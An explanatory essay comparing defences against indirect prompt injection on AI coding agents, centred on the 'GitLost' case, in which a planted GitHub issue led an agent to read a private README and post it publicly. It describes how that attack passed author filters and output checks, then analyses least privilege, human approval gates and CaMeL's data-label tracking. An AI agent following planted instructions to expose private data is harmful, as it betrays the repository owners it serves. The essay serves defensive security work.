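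| Defence | Effect on GitLost | Attacks it would miss | Useful work it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hidden text | None | Instructions in visible text | Hidden notes between a project's own agents |
| Narrow read access | Stops the leak | False labels, bad code, leaks from files still in reach | Work that draws on several repositories |
| Block public output | Stops the leak | Harm through internal tools | Automatic replies to outsiders |
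| Sandbox the agent | None | Misuse of permitted tools | Tasks that need blocked websites or files |
| Require human approval | Stops it if the reviewer notices | Harm that looks routine to the reviewer | Immediate, unattended replies |
| Separate planning from reading | Stops it with suitable rules on data | False information within an approved task | Tasks that change course as the agent learns more |

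Removing hidden text would have done nothing against GitLost, because the issue that MCP Directory reproduces had its questions in plain view. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), however, describes the instructions as concealed. The filter is still worth having because it would have stopped all 43 attacks in the census. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that does use hidden text, and the filter might also have helped there.

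Filtering content by who wrote it is stronger. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced that from 17 March, workflows on public repositories would automatically exclude GitHub content from people without an approved relationship to the project. MCP Directory says this filtering was active when Noma's attack succeeded, but doesn't explain how the issue got past it. The account that posted the issue may have counted as trusted, or the text may have reached the agent by a route the filter didn't cover.

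Even a working author filter doesn't suit every workflow. GitHub's documentation tells maintainers to switch it off for triage workflows that need to read everyone's issues. These are also the workflows that strangers can most easily attack.

Narrowing the agent's read access would have protected the private README whatever the model did. This applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. A commenter quoted by MCP Directory would go further and give the agent only permissions that the person using it also has. An agent started by a stranger's issue could then read only what that stranger can read. This resembles Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem.

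Restricting an agent to one repository can make it much less useful. GitHub describes how its Aspire team uses workflows to turn merged product changes into proposed documentation in another repository, which a restricted agent couldn't do. The team could instead grant access to only the repositories involved, but someone would have to keep that list up to date, and an attack could still leak anything in those repositories.

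Restrictions on output have to cover content as well as the type of action. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can't write to GitHub directly. It proposes changes, and a later stage checks whether the workflow permits that type of change, how many changes there are, and whether they contain secrets or unwanted material. A single comment quoting an ordinary README passed these checks. GitHub (2025) had also added a scan for secrets to its MCP server, but such scans detect credentials, so they would not stop an agent from publishing someone's salary.

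A stricter design would let the agent choose a label but not write a comment. Choosing one of eight labels reveals at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so leaking Noma's 32-character README at eight bits per character would take at least 86 runs. But the reporter would no longer get a written reply, and an attacker could still make the agent choose the wrong label.

Sandboxing didn't help in GitLost because the agent used only permitted tools, one to read the file and another to request a comment. GitHub's design isolates the agent from credentials and limits its network connections, which protects against the kinds of theft that Guan demonstrated. The sandbox would have mattered if the attacker had wanted the agent to send the file to an outside server.

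### Making human approval useful

Human approval could have caught GitLost at the last step. GitHub's documentation describes a gate that holds back the agent's proposed changes until a designated reviewer accepts them. GitHub enforces the gate outside the agent, so a planted instruction can't switch it off.

But the reviewer would have seen a short, polite reply containing a harmless-looking description of a test repository. Someone who didn't know the repository was private might well have approved the reply. The approval page would need to show where each part of the reply came from and who could read it once posted.

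Frequent confirmation requests also lead people to approve without looking. Invariant Labs ran its test in Claude Desktop, which asked for confirmation of individual tool calls by default, but noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring what the agent does.

A system could ask a reviewer for approval only when private information is about to become public. Suppose a workflow writes 100 replies a day and two of them use a private file. The reviewer would have a clear reason to check those two, and the other 98 could go out immediately. But the system has to identify which replies depend on private files, even after the model has rewritten the files' contents. CaMeL does this by tracking each piece of data.

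### CaMeL: fix the plan, then track the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that uses two models and an ordinary program. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to separate a model that can use tools from one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose Ines asks such a system to answer issue 212 using her project's public documentation.

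1. The planning model receives Ines's request and a list of available tools, but not the issue. It writes a short program that fetches the issue, extracts the reporter's question, searches the documentation and posts an answer.
2. An interpreter runs that program. Text in the issue can't add a step, because the program already exists and the planning model doesn't read what the tools return.
3. When the program needs to understand ordinary language, it calls a second model, which has no tools. This model might read the issue and return the reporter's question as a piece of text.
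4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. When it combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. If an action would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks Ines.

The first three steps protect the plan, but they don't fully protect the data it uses. If the plan is to send a document to an address in meeting notes, an attacker who edits the notes can change the address without changing the plan. The labels deal with this by allowing a rule that requires the address to come from Ines's contacts, or its owner to already have permission to read the document.

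Let $R(x)$ be the set of people allowed to read a piece of data $x$. If the system makes a reply $z$ from two pieces $x$ and $y$, then

$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

The system may show the reply to an audience $A$ only if $A\subseteq R(z)$, meaning everyone in the audience is allowed to read it. In GitLost, anyone could read the issue, but only people with access to the private repository could read its README. A reply made from both would have the same restriction as the README, so such a rule would stop the system from posting it publicly.

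CaMeL might have stopped GitLost even earlier. If the workflow's instructions had specified only public documentation, the plan would have had no step for reading private files. If the instructions had been to answer every question using any available repository, the plan might have let text in the issue determine that the private one was read. Only the labels would then have protected the private files.

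GitHub was developing a related system before the disclosure. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes labels for the trustworthiness and secrecy of data. At that point, the system tracked private data but did not yet prevent it from reaching public places, and GitHub Next acknowledged that its filtering could not stop leaks between repositories. Because the labels apply to the agent as well as the data, an agent cleared to read a private repository could lose the ability to post publicly, even when a reply contained nothing private. CaMeL labels each value separately, so it can allow that reply, but it must track each value through the program.

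### CaMeL's results and the problem of coding

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss for strong protection, although CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and someone has written the right security rules. It covers what the system does with data, but not whether the data is true. An attacker could still plant a false answer in a document, and the second model could repeat it in a summary without breaking any rule. Debenedetti and colleagues also discuss side channels, through which an attacker might infer private information from visible details such as how many times the program accesses a page.

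In this defence, the planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data, so a stronger model should make the restrictions less of a hindrance. The security guarantee doesn't require the model to be better at recognising attacks. A more capable model can therefore make a protected system more useful without increasing what a stranger's text is allowed to do.

Open-ended coding is much harder to fit into this design. When Ines asks for a bug fix, nobody knows in advance which files matter or what the tests will show. An ordinary agent reads an error, revises its diagnosis and chooses another step. If CaMeL's planning model also reads the error, untrusted text can influence the plan again, but otherwise the plan has to include every useful response to errors the model hasn't seen.

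The plan could allow a general loop of editing and testing, but then the attacker could influence most of the work without adding a new step. Trail of Bits made Copilot change one address in a lock file, and a plan that permits edits to project files might permit that edit too. The tests also need their own sandbox, because they are programs and the labels inside CaMeL's interpreter don't cover everything they do.

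*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes several simpler ways to limit an agent after it has read untrusted text. In one, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In another, a separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A triage agent could sort issues into categories this way without exposing the rest of the system to their text.

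The paper describes a design for coding agents in which an isolated model turns outside documentation into a strictly formatted description of a library's functions. This leaves less room for planted instructions but discards explanations and examples that a programmer might need. Ines could use this design to call an unfamiliar library, though it would be less helpful for finding out why a leap-day event disappears.

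### Can models become safe enough?

Some people expect trained resistance and detectors to make successful attacks rare enough for ordinary use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's tests with auto mode, where no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Without the added protection, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker later got past detectors in most scenarios, although that test did not include auto mode.

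This view doesn't require perfect security. People still use email and bank cards despite phishing and fraud because the losses are tolerable. Design limits can also fail. The harness flaws Meged found were in ordinary software, and GitLost depended on a token with too much access. Users may also switch off strict limits that get in their way, so a more resistant model may protect some people who would never maintain careful permissions.

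Others, including David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubt that the underlying flaw will ever disappear, so they want to limit what a deceived agent can do. Noma calls for defences as systematic as those against SQL injection, although language models have no equivalent of the fix that worked for SQL injection.

Invariant Labs also argues for limits outside the model because training can't anticipate every organisation's rules about who may see what. Even a model that recognised every attempt at manipulation could leak the README if it didn't know that the repository was private or that its reply would be public. Better training can teach the model to check these facts, but the harness still has to supply that information reliably.

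OpenAI has moved towards this view while continuing to train its models against attacks. In December 2025, it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the problem to social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates a person instead of breaking into a computer. A company expects some customers to lie to its support staff, so it trains the staff and limits the refunds they can give. OpenAI argues that agents need similar limits, because a filter can't always tell a manipulative message from an honest one.

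The comparison explains why better judgement and narrower permissions can work together, but it may understate the difficulty. A message that deceives one employee may not deceive the next, but many organisations use copies of the same model, so a message that deceives one copy may also deceive others. An attacker can also practise privately on that model, as Shade did in Gray Swan's tests, before sending anything to a target.

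How much these arguments matter depends on the number of attacks and what a successful one can reach. Suppose a company has 200 public repositories and each receives one planted issue a month (these numbers are invented). If the company's model and detectors let through one attack in 1,000, it should expect 2.4 successful attacks a year. At the same rate, Ines, with one repository and one planted issue a year, would expect one successful attack every 1,000 years. If the company's public agents can't read private code, successful attacks won't leak any, though they could still do other damage.

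The case for trained resistance is therefore strongest where strict limits would stop the agent from doing its job, as they often would in open-ended coding. For an agent that responds to public issues and has access to private code, the case for limiting access is much stronger, because the organisation can remove that access today without waiting for a model that never mistakes a stranger's question for a colleague's.
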